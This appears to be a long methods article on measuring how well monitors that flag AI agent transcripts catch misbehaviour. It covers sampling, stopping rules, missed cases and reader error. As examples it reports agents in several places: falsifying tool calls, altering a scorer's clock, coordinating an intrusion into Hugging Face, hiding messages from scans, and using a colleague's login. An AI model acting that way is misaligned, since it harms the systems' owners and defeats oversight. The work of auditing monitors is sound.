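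The design effect matters when a team first picks some tasks and then reads several runs of each, or when it wants to generalise to tasks outside the frame, as most readers of benchmark reviews do. If the team draws transcripts at random from the whole frame and makes a claim only about that frame, the ordinary formulas hold, however alike the runs are.

Mohl and colleagues treated transcripts as independent and suggest that their intervals may be "overly conservative" for benchmarks whose tasks are highly correlated. But if runs of the same task tend to get the same verdict, the intervals are usually too narrow.

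A team can estimate ρ from an earlier review. Once it has read the transcripts, it can avoid needing ρ by calculating a rate for each task and basing the interval on how much those rates vary.

### Stopping when the result looks good

All these calculations assume that the team decides how many transcripts to read before it starts. Suppose instead that a team hopes to show that few of the 1,000 flags are real. It checks its running total after every 20 randomly chosen transcripts and plans to stop as soon as 10% or fewer of the flags it has read are real. If the true precision is 16%, the team has about a 36% chance of stopping at the first check and about a 40% chance of stopping by the second. If it had committed to reading 180 transcripts, its chance of finding that 10% or fewer were real would have been about 1%.

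If a team checks its estimate repeatedly and stops reading when it likes the result, it is more likely to report a result that is wrong by chance. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at any one check. The chance that at least one interval misses is about 14% over five evenly spaced checks and about 19% over ten. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about tests that stop once an estimate looks accurate enough. Reading more transcripts because the result is disappointing causes the same problem.

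Lawyers face this problem when they review documents ranked by software and must decide when to stop. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, studied a common rule in which reviewers set aside a random sample of relevant documents as a test and stop once they have found the target share of it. With a target of half and a sample of ten, reviewers stop after finding, on average, only about 45% of all relevant documents. Lewis and colleagues corrected the rule by changing how many of the sampled documents reviewers must find, which adds at most one. They also found that a larger test sample usually reduces the total amount of reading, because reviewers with a small sample have to read far past the target to be sure of reaching it.

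The simplest remedy is to fix the number of readings in advance and report the result whatever it is. A team that wants a few chances to stop can schedule them and use stricter intervals. With five scheduled checks, a 99% interval at each keeps the chance that any of them misses the true value below 5%. A 99% interval is about 31% wider than a 95% one, so the same final margin requires about 73% more readings.

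A team that wants to be able to stop at any point needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% probability that every one of them contains the true value. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) presents one for a finite list. In its simplest version, the team gives equal weight to every possible number of real flags from 0 to 1,000, then updates the weights by Bayes' theorem after each verdict. The interval contains every number that still has more than a twentieth of its starting weight. In one of the paper's examples, 61 draws from an urn of 650 green and 350 red balls were enough to conclude that most were green.

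Being able to stop at any time makes the interval wider. For 29 real flags in 180 transcripts read, this method gives a range of 91 to 257 real flags in the full set, compared with 115 to 222 for the ordinary Wilson interval. A team that will read 180 transcripts anyway should use the Wilson interval.

A team can also adapt its sampling to what it has learned. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that is more likely to send an item to human reviewers when a language model's judgement of it is a poor guide to theirs. Every item keeps some chance of selection, and the confidence interval stays valid whenever the team stops. On a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to get an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with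 about 1,100 for the best competing method. With a sample size fixed in advance, a team would need at most about 385 random labels for an interval of that width, so the flexibility to stop at any time requires many more labels, even with adaptive selection.

Another approach is to stop when the interval is narrow enough, whatever the estimate is. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) built a tool for the UK AI Security Institute that applies this rule to model tests. It saves model runs, not human reading. In nine trials with about 2,000 planned runs each, the tool cut runs by 57% to 97%, and the scores differed from the full results by at most 2.2 points.

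Stopping once the interval is narrow enough is risky for rare behaviour, because intervals are narrowest when the estimated rate is near zero. After 35 false flags in a row, Wilson's interval is less than ten percentage points wide. If 5% of the flags were real, a team that stopped at that width would have about a one in six chance of stopping without having found a real case. As a safeguard, Pilditch's tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is when the estimated rate is below 1%. None of the nine trials had a rate low enough to trigger this safeguard, though Pilditch tested it separately.

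### Adding the monitor's labels to the estimate

The monitor has labelled all 100,000 transcripts, but people can read only a few. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method that can combine the monitor's labels with human labels without assuming the monitor is accurate. In the paper's applications, confidence intervals that treated a model's predictions as the truth missed the correct value every time.

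The method starts with a random sample that people have read and corrects it for having too many or too few flagged transcripts:

estimated prevalence = share real among those read + λ × (share flagged among all − share flagged among those read)

The weight λ controls how much the monitor's labels affect the estimate. In the example, the monitor flags 1% of all transcripts. Suppose a team reads a random 1,000 of the 100,000 transcripts, and by chance 15 of them are flagged instead of the expected ten. Readers confirm three real positives, so the uncorrected estimate is 0.3%. With λ = 0.16, the corrected estimate is 0.003 + 0.16 × (0.010 − 0.015), or 0.22%.

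*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased. A bad monitor can therefore make the estimate less precise but can't bias it. The original method sets λ to 1. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data, and its tests and theory suggest that this is "essentially never worse" than using the human labels alone.

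| Method, with 1,000 readings | Standard error of the estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| Human verdicts only | 0.14 points |
| Monitor's labels added with λ = 1 | 0.30 points |
| Monitor's labels added with λ = 0.16, the best weight | 0.13 points |
| Separate random samples of 156 flagged and 844 unflagged transcripts | 0.07 points |

When the monitor's labels get full weight, their many false positives add more noise than their few correct flags remove, and even the best weight barely helps. The labels are much more useful for deciding which transcripts to read.

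*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that the method reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about ρ² when the monitor has labelled many more transcripts than people have. Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the monitor's labels and people's verdicts, and the paper shows how to calculate it from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. When both real positives and flags are rare, ρ² is roughly sensitivity × precision. In the example, that is 0.8 × 0.16, or about 0.13.

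| Prevalence | Precision of the example's monitor | Approximate share of reading saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 71% |
| 2% | 66% | 52% |
| 0.2% | 16% | 13% |
| 0.02% | 2% | 1% |

The same monitor can therefore save reviewers most of the reading when the behaviour is common but almost none when it is rare. Chen and colleagues also show that no other unbiased method can save more when the labels are yes-or-no and the random sample is large.

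The savings in human ratings can be large in more favourable cases. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) shows that a study needing the precision of 200 human ratings can get it from 65 if a language-model judge with a ρ² of 0.7 rates 2,000 items. Adding more judge ratings soon stops helping, because the study will always need at least 200 × (1 − 0.7), or 60, human ratings. Kim also calculates that having people read more where the judge is less reliable brings a benefit of at most about 13% when the judge's ρ² is 0.8 for one kind of item and 0.1 for another, and barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

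Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, where it gives the precision of about one and a half times as many human labels, and not worth using when ρ² is below 0.2. The example's monitor falls below 0.2. Within the 1,000 flags, the split between its high and low scores does slightly better, with a ρ² of about 0.24. But a team that samples the two score groups in proportion to their size already gets this benefit, so the correction would add nothing.

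The correction is necessary even when a judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge's yes-or-no labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When two groups didn't differ, tests using the uncorrected labels found a difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

The sample that people label has to be random, and it can't include transcripts that the team used to improve the monitor, because the monitor will make fewer mistakes on those than on the rest. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each group under comparison, which is far too few for rare behaviour. A random 30 of the 100,000 transcripts would include at least one real positive only about one time in 17, and without one the team cannot estimate ρ² or choose a sensible λ.

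## Checking for cases the monitor missed

Reading flagged transcripts shows how many flags are correct. Estimating the monitor's sensitivity also requires an estimate of how many real cases it missed, and those are all in unflagged transcripts.

### Why reading flags cannot measure sensitivity

If the team in the example reads all 1,000 flagged transcripts and none of the other 99,000, it finds 160 real positives and 840 harmless transcripts. Calculated from these transcripts alone, the monitor's sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 0%, because the monitor flagged everything the team read. The true figures are 80% and 99.2%.

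Medical researchers call this verification bias, which occurs when patients who test positive are more likely than others to get the definitive check. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy, so the five cancers found suggest 50 in the whole group. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way gives about 67 cancers, which lowers the scan's estimated sensitivity to 57%.

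Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published this correction in 1983. For a monitor, it is:

sensitivity = (F × a) ÷ (F × a + U × b)

Here F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts, and a and b are the shares of the transcripts read in each group that are real cases. This is the same arithmetic as weighting a stratified sample. It works if only the flag and chance determined which transcripts people read. If readers opened the unflagged transcripts that looked suspicious, b will probably be too high and the monitor will look worse than it is.

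Flagged and unflagged transcripts also need equally careful review. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. The same would happen if reviewers studied the flagged transcripts closely and only skimmed the unflagged ones.

Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had this bias without their authors recognising it.

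The correction is unstable when readers find very few missed cases. In the scan example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 people with normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a study of a cervical cancer test that found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have lowered that figure to 70%. A heart-scan study found 32 missed cases and had a corrected sensitivity of 65%, which would have been 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40. Its estimate was much more stable even though it had checked only 13% of its patients, compared with 28% in the cervical cancer study.

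### The elusion test

Lawyers have a similar problem when they use software to search for documents relevant to a lawsuit. To avoid reading every file the software classifies as irrelevant, they read a random sample of those files. This check is called an elusion test, and elusion is the share of the files classified as irrelevant that are actually relevant. For a monitor, the same quantity is the false omission rate.

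Suppose the team in the example reads a random 600 of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts, which takes one person ten weeks, and finds no real cases. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the false omission rate is 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%. Even at 0.5%, the monitor would have missed 495 cases among the 99,000. With 160 cases found among the flags, its sensitivity could be as low as 160 ÷ (160 + 495), or 24%.

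If one of the 600 unflagged transcripts the team read contains a real case, it represents 165 cases, because the team read one in every 165 unflagged transcripts. The estimated sensitivity then falls from 100% to 49%.

| Real cases among the 600 | Chance of this result when 40 are missed | Estimated missed cases | Estimated sensitivity | 95% lower limit on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 0 | 100% | 24% |
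| 1 | 19% | 165 | 49% | 17% |
| 2 | 2% | 330 | 33% | 13% |

No possible result gives an estimate close to the true sensitivity of 80%. The team should therefore report the limit as well as the estimate, particularly when the estimate is 100%.

If the team finds no cases, the number of readings it needs to show that sensitivity is at least s is about:

n = 3 × U × s ÷ [K × (1 − s)]

To show that the monitor's sensitivity is at least 80%, reviewers would have to show that it missed no more than 40 cases. That takes about 7,400 readings of unflagged transcripts without finding a missed case, or about two and a half years of work for one person. The attempt would probably fail, because the monitor did miss 40 cases, and 7,400 readings would turn up three of them on average. Finding three would give the correct estimate of 80%, but with a 95% interval from about 58% to 95%.

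A small elusion test is much more informative when the behaviour is common. If the flagged transcripts contained 7,500 real cases and there were 35,000 unflagged transcripts, reading 56 of the unflagged ones and finding no cases would be enough to show that the monitor's sensitivity is at least 80%.

These calculations assume that the team knows K exactly because it has read every flag. If it has read only a sample, K has its own margin of error, which widens the range for sensitivity.

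### The false omission rate and the share missed

When a behaviour is rare, the false omission rate is low even for a useless monitor. Here are three versions of the monitor in the example, including one that never flags anything.

| What the monitor flags | Unflagged transcripts | Missed cases | False omission rate | Share of real positives missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 99,000 | 40 | 0.04% | 20% |
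| Only the 100 high-scoring ones | 99,900 | 130 | 0.13% | 65% |
| Nothing | 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% | 100% |

A report that gave only the false omission rate could show that 99.8% of the transcripts the last monitor cleared were harmless, but the same would be true of transcripts picked at random.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, mislabel a false omission rate as a false negative rate. They studied 44,588 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to see how often agents revealed private details about their owners. Claude Haiku, a small language model, flagged 9,601 posts and left 34,987 unflagged. People read a random 361 of the unflagged posts and found six disclosures, or 1.7%. This is a false omission rate because it measures the share of unflagged posts that contained a disclosure. A false negative rate is the share of all real disclosures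 that the model missed.

The study gives enough numbers to calculate the share missed.

| Claude Haiku's verdict | Posts | Read by people | Real disclosures among those read | Estimated real disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, high confidence | 6,220 | 376 | 331 (88.0%) | 5,476 |
| Disclosure, medium confidence | 3,381 | 224 | 132 (58.9%) | 1,992 |
| No disclosure | 34,987 | 361 | 6 (1.7%) | 582 |
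| Total | 44,588 | 961 | | 8,050 |

The model missed about 582 of 8,050 disclosures, or 7%. Allowing for sampling error in the 361 posts, the share missed could be roughly 3% to 14%. But the study's main analysis counts only high-confidence flags as disclosures, so it also misses the 1,992 real disclosures flagged with medium confidence. That brings the share missed to about 32%, nearly 20 times the 1.7% the study reports.

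This affects Luo and colleagues' conclusion that over-flagging is a greater concern than missed disclosures. The conclusion is correct if all flags count, since there are about 2,130 false flags and 582 missed disclosures. If only high-confidence flags count, missed disclosures outnumber false flags by about 2,570 to 740. The study's main finding still holds because Luo and colleagues chose the stricter rule to get a conservative estimate. They report disclosures in 14.0% of posts, and the corrected figure is about 18%. Their simulations of labelling errors also correctly apply the 1.7% to the unflagged posts.

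### What people found outside the flags

People can find cases the monitor missed by reading every transcript, as a small company did for its own agent. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model judges each conversation, and an automatic gate decides whether it passes. In one batch, people reading the transcripts identified nine recurring problems, of which the gate had caught two (22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, but the gate had failed none of the conversations, so a review of only flagged conversations would have missed all 23.

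The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of the 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 were about the contents of the customer's cart or about orders that the agent mishandled at the confirmation step. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it recorded 113 of the 114 as brand voice problems. The gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

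The "one in five" in the title therefore describes the gate, not what the model could recognise. A team that reports a monitor's sensitivity needs to say whether a case counts as detected when the model mentions it, when the score passes a threshold, or when a person receives an alert. The judge's sensitivity could be much higher than the gate's, but this can't be established from the notes because nobody labelled the 220 conversations to check which notes were right. Some were probably false alarms, since the judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations, while two people who read a separate sample of 80 found defects in only 16 between them.

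The one-in-five figure is also only a rough guide. Zhang and colleagues pool results from batches in which people counted different things, including recurring problems and individual defects. The conversations came from a program that generated difficult scenarios, so they contain more of the problems the gate handles worst than ordinary traffic would.

Zhang and colleagues also show why a monitor's flags can't always be corrected statistically. A formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 estimates prevalence from the share of cases flagged:

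prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a monitor flags nothing, the formula gives zero or a negative number, however many cases the monitor missed. When the behaviour is rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can also change the result substantially. In the example, the monitor flags 1% of transcripts with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.16%, and the formula correctly gives a prevalence of 0.2%. If the team believed the specificity was 99.0%, the formula would give zero.

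*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested whether a file of written rules changes how coding agents behave. A program searched the agents' final messages for phrases showing, for example, that an agent had asked a person to confirm a destructive action. Dhuri first read only the messages the program flagged. All seven flags for seeking confirmation were correct, as were all 16 for pointing out a malicious instruction that Dhuri had planted. Dhuri then read cases beyond the flagged ones.

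A broader phrase search found 70 more candidates across five kinds of statement, and Dhuri confirmed 68. The original search had missed messages that used the phrase "decision needed from a person". The count for seeking confirmation rose from seven to 28, allowing for one later reversal.

| What the agent did in its final message | Correct flags from the original search | Confirmed in the end | Messages never read for this | Sensitivity of the original search |
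|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation before a destructive action | 7 | 28 | 16 | 16% to 25% |
| Pointed out the planted instruction | 16 | 27 | 18 | 36% to 59% |
| Called a planted software package suspicious | 12 | 20 | 19 | 31% to 60% |

The sensitivities are ranges because Dhuri never read the messages in the fourth column, which neither search selected. Each sensitivity is at the top of its range if none of those messages qualifies and at the bottom if all do. There are only 53 of them, and reading them all would have reduced each range to a single figure.

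The missed cases also changed the comparison between groups. On the first reading, agents appeared to have asked for confirmation in two of 15 runs with no file, one of 15 with a rules file, and four of 15 with a neutral file of similar length. The final counts were 11, eight and nine. The group with no file moved from second to first, although neither ranking is reliable with 15 runs per group. If a monitor misses different shares of cases in different groups, comparing the groups by their confirmed flags can give the wrong answer even when every flag is correct.

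### Cheaper ways to look for missed cases

Reviewers who read unflagged transcripts at random have to read many to find one the monitor missed, because nearly all of them are harmless. Several methods require less reading, but each relies on an assumption about the missed cases.

Reading transcripts that scored just below the monitor's threshold is a good way to find more missed cases and to decide whether to lower the threshold. Suppose 2,000 of the unflagged transcripts in the example are in this band and contain 30 of the 40 missed cases. A random sample of 600 from the band would include about nine missed cases, while a random sample of 600 from all the unflagged transcripts would have only a 22% chance of including any.

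Concentrating readings on the band is a poor way to set an upper limit on the total number missed, because the other 97,000 transcripts could contain any number of cases. If the team read 300 transcripts from the band and 300 from the rest, and found no cases in the rest, there could still be up to 970 there. The limit was 495 when all 600 readings were spread evenly across the unflagged transcripts. To rely on the band alone, the team would have to assume that the monitor gives every real case at least a fairly high score. That assumption can fail: METR's monitor gave a score of 0 to the run in which an agent altered the scorer's clock.

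Another option is to run a second detector and see how many of its finds the monitor also flagged. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check what share of a new catch has marks. For two detectors, the formula is:

estimated real positives = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

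The team counts only cases that people have confirmed. Suppose a second detector finds 100 real positives in the example, and the monitor had flagged 80 of them. The estimated total is 160 × 100 ÷ 80 = 200, which matches the true total.

This works only if the second detector is no more likely to catch cases the monitor caught than cases it missed. Two language models with similar instructions will probably both catch the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones. If 90 of the second detector's 100 finds were already flagged, the estimated total would be about 178, and the team would think the monitor had missed 18 cases instead of 40. Detectors that work in different ways, such as a language model and a log of network traffic, are more likely to make independent mistakes. Cases that neither can detect will still be missing from the estimate.

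The two people who read 80 of the coffee brand's conversations, for example, flagged 15 and nine, with eight in common, which gives an estimate of about 17 conversations with defects. Together they found 16, so they seem to have missed only about one. But they worked from the same transcripts and the same written definitions, so both could have missed the same subtle defects, and the estimate is best read as a minimum.

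A second detector can expose a gap in the first one's coverage even when it can't support an estimate. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR ran 12 scans over its transcripts, each for a different behaviour. The scan for agents communicating outside their main message board missed a method in which agents hid messages in the properties of stored files. A scan for deleted messages happened to find it.

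A team can also plant transcripts that it knows contain the behaviour and count how many the monitor flags. This takes the same amount of work however rare the behaviour is, and nobody has to read unflagged transcripts. If the planted transcripts go through the whole system, they also test whether a detection leads to an alert. A few planted conversations with obvious mistakes about orders would have shown that the judge's scores had no effect on the coffee brand's gate.

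People can plant only the kinds of cases they have thought of, which limits what this method can measure. Suppose there are 200 real positives. The monitor catches 160 of the 170 that resemble the planted cases and misses all 30 of a kind that nobody thought to plant, so its true sensitivity is 80%. If the team plants 100 cases, the monitor will flag about 94, and the 95% interval would be 88% to 97%, which excludes the true value. Planting more cases of the same kinds would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

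All these methods are most useful alongside a random sample of unflagged transcripts. The sample may be too small to give a useful limit on sensitivity, but it is the only check here that gives every missed case a chance of being found without assuming what it looks like.

### Tracing messages back to the agents that wrote them

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack and used a second record to measure what their transcripts had left out. They began with transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or the vulnerabilities the agents used. They had about 285 of these by the end of their first visit, on July 31.

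Like a monitor, the search could miss agents, because it found only those whose transcripts matched the search terms. Reading the 285 more carefully could not have shown how many agents were missing. But the investigators also had a copy of the message board the agents had used to coordinate, and OpenAI had not compiled that copy by searching for signs of intrusion.

In early August, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding files, and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators traced only three of those to agents in the 285 transcripts. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six. It also repeated the check with 2,000 random messages. About 300 were clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI traced 25% of those to the 285 transcripts. The share was roughly 30% after allowing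 for agents that the search had failed to recognise.

The investigators had already asked for broader data on August 3. They had also offered to continue with the data they had if their report described the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because collecting more would take substantial time. When OpenAI shared the 30% figure on August 12, it invited them back to study a more complete set.

The new set contained 1,196 transcripts, including some of the original 285. OpenAI selected the new set with a simple search for the name of the board's storage location followed by "zz", the prefix that agents put on their messages. The investigators then drew a new random sample of 100 messages.

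| Transcripts searched | Messages traced | Messages with an author in the set |
|---|---|---|
| About 285, selected by signs of intrusion | 15 about the attack, from a random 100 | 3 in METR's search, 6 in OpenAI's |
| The same 285 | About 300 about the attack, from a random 2,000 | 25% traced, roughly 30% after allowing for errors |
| About 1,300, after adding those that used the board | A random 100 on any subject | 99 |

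The investigators traced 93 of the last 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them. They traced six more only to an agent, mostly because its transcript ended too early or a system reset had erased part of it. They could not determine who wrote the remaining message. METR based its conclusion that its agents were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board on these results. The estimate from the sample is 99%, with a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 95%.

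A check like this takes little work because the messages already exist and each can be traced to its author. Tracing 100 messages was enough to show that the original set of agents was badly incomplete. If 90% of the attack messages had come from agents in that set, the chance of tracing six or fewer out of 15 to it would have been less than one in 10,000.

The result applies to messages rather than agents, because an agent that wrote thousands of messages is far more likely to appear in the sample than one that wrote a single message. If the transcripts had left out 100 agents that wrote one message each, those agents would account for less than 0.2% of the roughly 63,000 messages on the board, and a sample of 100 messages would have about an 85% chance of missing them all. Sampling agent names from the board would be a better way to check how many agents were missing.

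The second check was also less independent than the first. OpenAI had selected the new transcripts because they mentioned the board, and the investigators tested the selection with messages from the same board. A high score therefore shows only that the search for users of the board worked. METR found agents sharing files outside the board, through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets. Its scans suggest these routes carried only a small minority of the relevant communication.

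The investigators also checked the board data for omissions. The full copy had about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with "zz". They and an OpenAI researcher examined the remaining 18.8 million and concluded that these did not look like deliberate messages. This is an elusion test on the entries that the search for "zz" had excluded, and even a large sample of them cannot rule out missed messages. If they had read 10,000 at random and found no messages, the 18.8 million could still have contained up to about 5,600.

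A scan can miss cases even when the set of transcripts is nearly complete. METR's earlier scan for deception missed the falsified tool calls, which the investigators discovered on their last visit. They then wrote a scan for tampering, which led them to the 96 transcripts with falsified calls. The investigators knew from other work that the agent that had founded the message board had also falsified calls, but the new scan missed these. METR therefore expects the true number to be somewhat higher than 96.

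## Mistakes made by the readers

Reviewers test a monitor against the reference label, which is the readers' final verdict on each transcript. Readers miss some real cases and wrongly confirm some harmless transcripts, so their verdicts, like the monitor's, have a sensitivity and a specificity. If reviewers don't account for these, they can report the wrong rate even from a perfectly drawn sample.

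### Correcting a rate for reader errors

Suppose readers confirm 16% of the 1,000 flagged transcripts in the example, but recognise only 90% of real cases and correctly reject only 95% of harmless transcripts. The Rogan-Gladen formula can correct for readers' mistakes as it does for monitors', with the share confirmed in place of the share flagged. It gives (0.16 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.11 ÷ 0.85, or about 13%. So about 129 of the flagged transcripts would be real cases, although readers confirmed 160. They would have confirmed about 116 of the 129 real cases and, by mistake, about 44 of the 871 harmless transcripts.

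The corrected share depends mainly on the readers' specificity, because most of the transcripts they read are harmless. It would be 17% with a specificity of 99%, and 7.5% with a specificity of 90%. Lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 80% would raise it only from 13% to 15%.

The correction also widens the 95% interval for the reader who confirmed 29 of 180 flags, from 11.5%–22.2% to 7.6%–20.2%, even assuming the error rates are known exactly. A team can estimate those rates by giving readers transcripts whose answers it already knows, either because it planted the behaviour or because a panel has studied them closely. If readers wrongly confirm five of 100 harmless transcripts, their specificity could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%, and the corrected share could be from 6% to 16%.

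The test transcripts also need to resemble the ones in the review. Flagged transcripts that turn out to be harmless often look suspicious, which is why the monitor flagged them. A reader who correctly judges 99% of ordinary transcripts to be harmless may do so for far fewer of these. Most teams would probably do better to reduce the errors than to rely on the formula.

### False finds among unflagged transcripts

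Reader errors distort estimates most when real cases are rarest. A random sample of 600 of the example's unflagged transcripts will usually contain no real cases. Readers with 99% specificity would still wrongly label about six of 600 clean transcripts as real cases. Each sampled transcript represents 165 unflagged ones, so the team would estimate that the monitor had missed 990 cases and put its sensitivity at 14%, when the true figure is 80%.

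The Rogan-Gladen formula can't correct for these mistakes because its estimate changes too much with small differences in the number of false finds. Six finds in 600 transcripts is 1%, the rate expected from readers with 99% specificity if every transcript is clean, so the formula estimates zero missed cases. If chance produced eight false finds, it would estimate about 370.

A second reading works much better. If another person rereads the six finds with the same specificity, and makes mistakes independently of the first reader, only 0.06 false finds will remain on average. Rereading the six takes four hours, compared with 400 for the original 600 transcripts. Some mistakes will survive, because both readers can mistake a harmless command for an alarming one. Even so, no team should report a missed case in unflagged transcripts until a second reader has confirmed it.

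### Written criteria

Readers need a written definition of the behaviour before they start, with examples of what does and does not count. Without one, a reader and a monitor may disagree only because they are using different definitions.

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) found false positives when language models judged short answers written from source passages, not agent runs. They planted one false claim in the passages for each question and had three models answer from the altered version. The same models then judged every answer, including their own, against the original passages. An automatic label recorded whether each answer had repeated the planted claim. By that label, 209 of the judges' 1,348 flags were false positives.

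One person then reviewed 25 of these apparent false positives and found no clear false alarms. In 22, the judge had caught a real error other than the planted one. For example, one answer avoided the planted claim but credited an accounting rule to the wrong body. In two others the automatic label was wrong, and the last case was unclear. The judges were told to flag any factual error, but the label covered only the planted one.

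Selvam and Ghosh mention an upper limit of about 12% on the share of apparent false alarms that were genuine. That limit would be valid for a random sample, but they chose the cases to cover different kinds of answer. They present the review as a way to find the cause of the disagreement, not to estimate a rate. The reviewer also used a strict standard for what counted as an error.

A reader can judge a flag correctly and still leave another problem in the transcript unreported. Suppose the team is looking for cheating, and a flagged agent didn't cheat but did delete a user's files. A reader who marks the flag as false is right about cheating, but the team may never learn that the files were deleted. The form should ask whether the behaviour the team is looking for occurred and, separately, whether anything else in the transcript needs attention.

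Readers may also add conditions that are not in the definition. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), a language model took the user's place and continued real coding sessions from SWE-chat, to test whether coding agents would exceed their instructions. Three automatic judges each checked for one behaviour: using a colleague's login details, getting round a read-only file, or changing files when the user had only asked questions.

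To check the judges, one person read ten runs for each judge: four it had flagged, three it had not, and three borderline ones. This person had the judge's instructions but did not know its verdicts or which model was running.

| Behaviour | Runs read | Decided | Annotator agreed with the judge | Precision, weighted to all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a colleague's login details | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
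| Getting round a read-only file | 10 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Changing files when asked only questions | 10 | 10 | 7 | 55% |

In all three disagreements, the agent had changed only comments or documentation, which the annotator did not count. The instructions covered any change to a file, so Lim and Neo concluded that the annotator had misread them and kept the judge's verdicts. This choice affects the result, because the judge flagged 52 of 300 runs for this behaviour, and at a precision of 55% only about 29 of them would count.

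Their conclusion follows from the wording of the instructions. Routinely rechecking only the disagreements, however, favours the monitor, because nobody looks again at cases where the monitor and the reader made the same mistake. Ten runs are also very few, and even if they were a simple random sample, agreement in all ten would be compatible with disagreement in up to 26% of runs. Lim and Neo say the check was meant only to detect serious faults in the judges.

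Larger groups of readers can share an unwritten rule too. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which measures how agents persuade, deceive and coerce one another, had 247 people recruited online rate 300 transcripts. One question asked whether an agent had offered to change its proposal. The automatic scorer counted offers made at any point in the conversation, as the question literally asked. The readers worked separately, but they consistently ignored offers made after the other agent had rejected the proposal. A trial on a few transcripts, followed by a discussion of the disagreements, would probably expose a rule like this before the main reading begins.

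### Blinding

A reader who knows that the monitor gave a transcript a high score may look harder for misconduct or see it in an ambiguous action. Blinding means hiding the monitor's verdict and anything else that could sway the reader. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, two experts judged each output without knowing which model had produced it, its reference label, its automatic scores, or the other expert's judgement.

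Even when the score is hidden, knowing that every transcript in the pile was flagged can influence readers. The team can mix in unflagged transcripts, which it has to read anyway to estimate sensitivity, and present them all in random order.

The main argument against blinding is that it wastes useful information. A monitor that points to one suspicious command in a 10,000-word transcript can help a reader who would otherwise have missed it. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators saw the judge's output beside the full transcript and assessed each error the judge had reported. They took about 20 minutes per transcript on one benchmark and 30 on another that involved code. This is a sensible way to check reported errors, but it gives annotators little reason to look for errors the judge missed.

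A team can get both benefits by asking for two verdicts. The reader first reads the transcript blind and records a verdict, then reads the monitor's explanation and records a second. The blind verdict should be used to measure agreement with the monitor. If the explanation points to something the reader overlooked, the second verdict is more likely to be correct. The team should keep both, because comparing them shows how often readers miss things and how often the explanation changes their minds.

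### Double reading and adjudication

In double reading, two people judge the same transcript independently. The team then needs a rule for combining their verdicts. The table shows the results of four rules for the example's 1,000 flags, of which 160 are real, if each reader has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real flags confirmed | False flags confirmed |
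|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 90% | 95% | 144 | 42 |
| Both readers must confirm | 81% | 99.75% | 130 | 2 |
| Either reader can confirm | 99% | 90.25% | 158 | 82 |
| A third reader settles disagreements | 97% | 99.3% | 156 | 6 |

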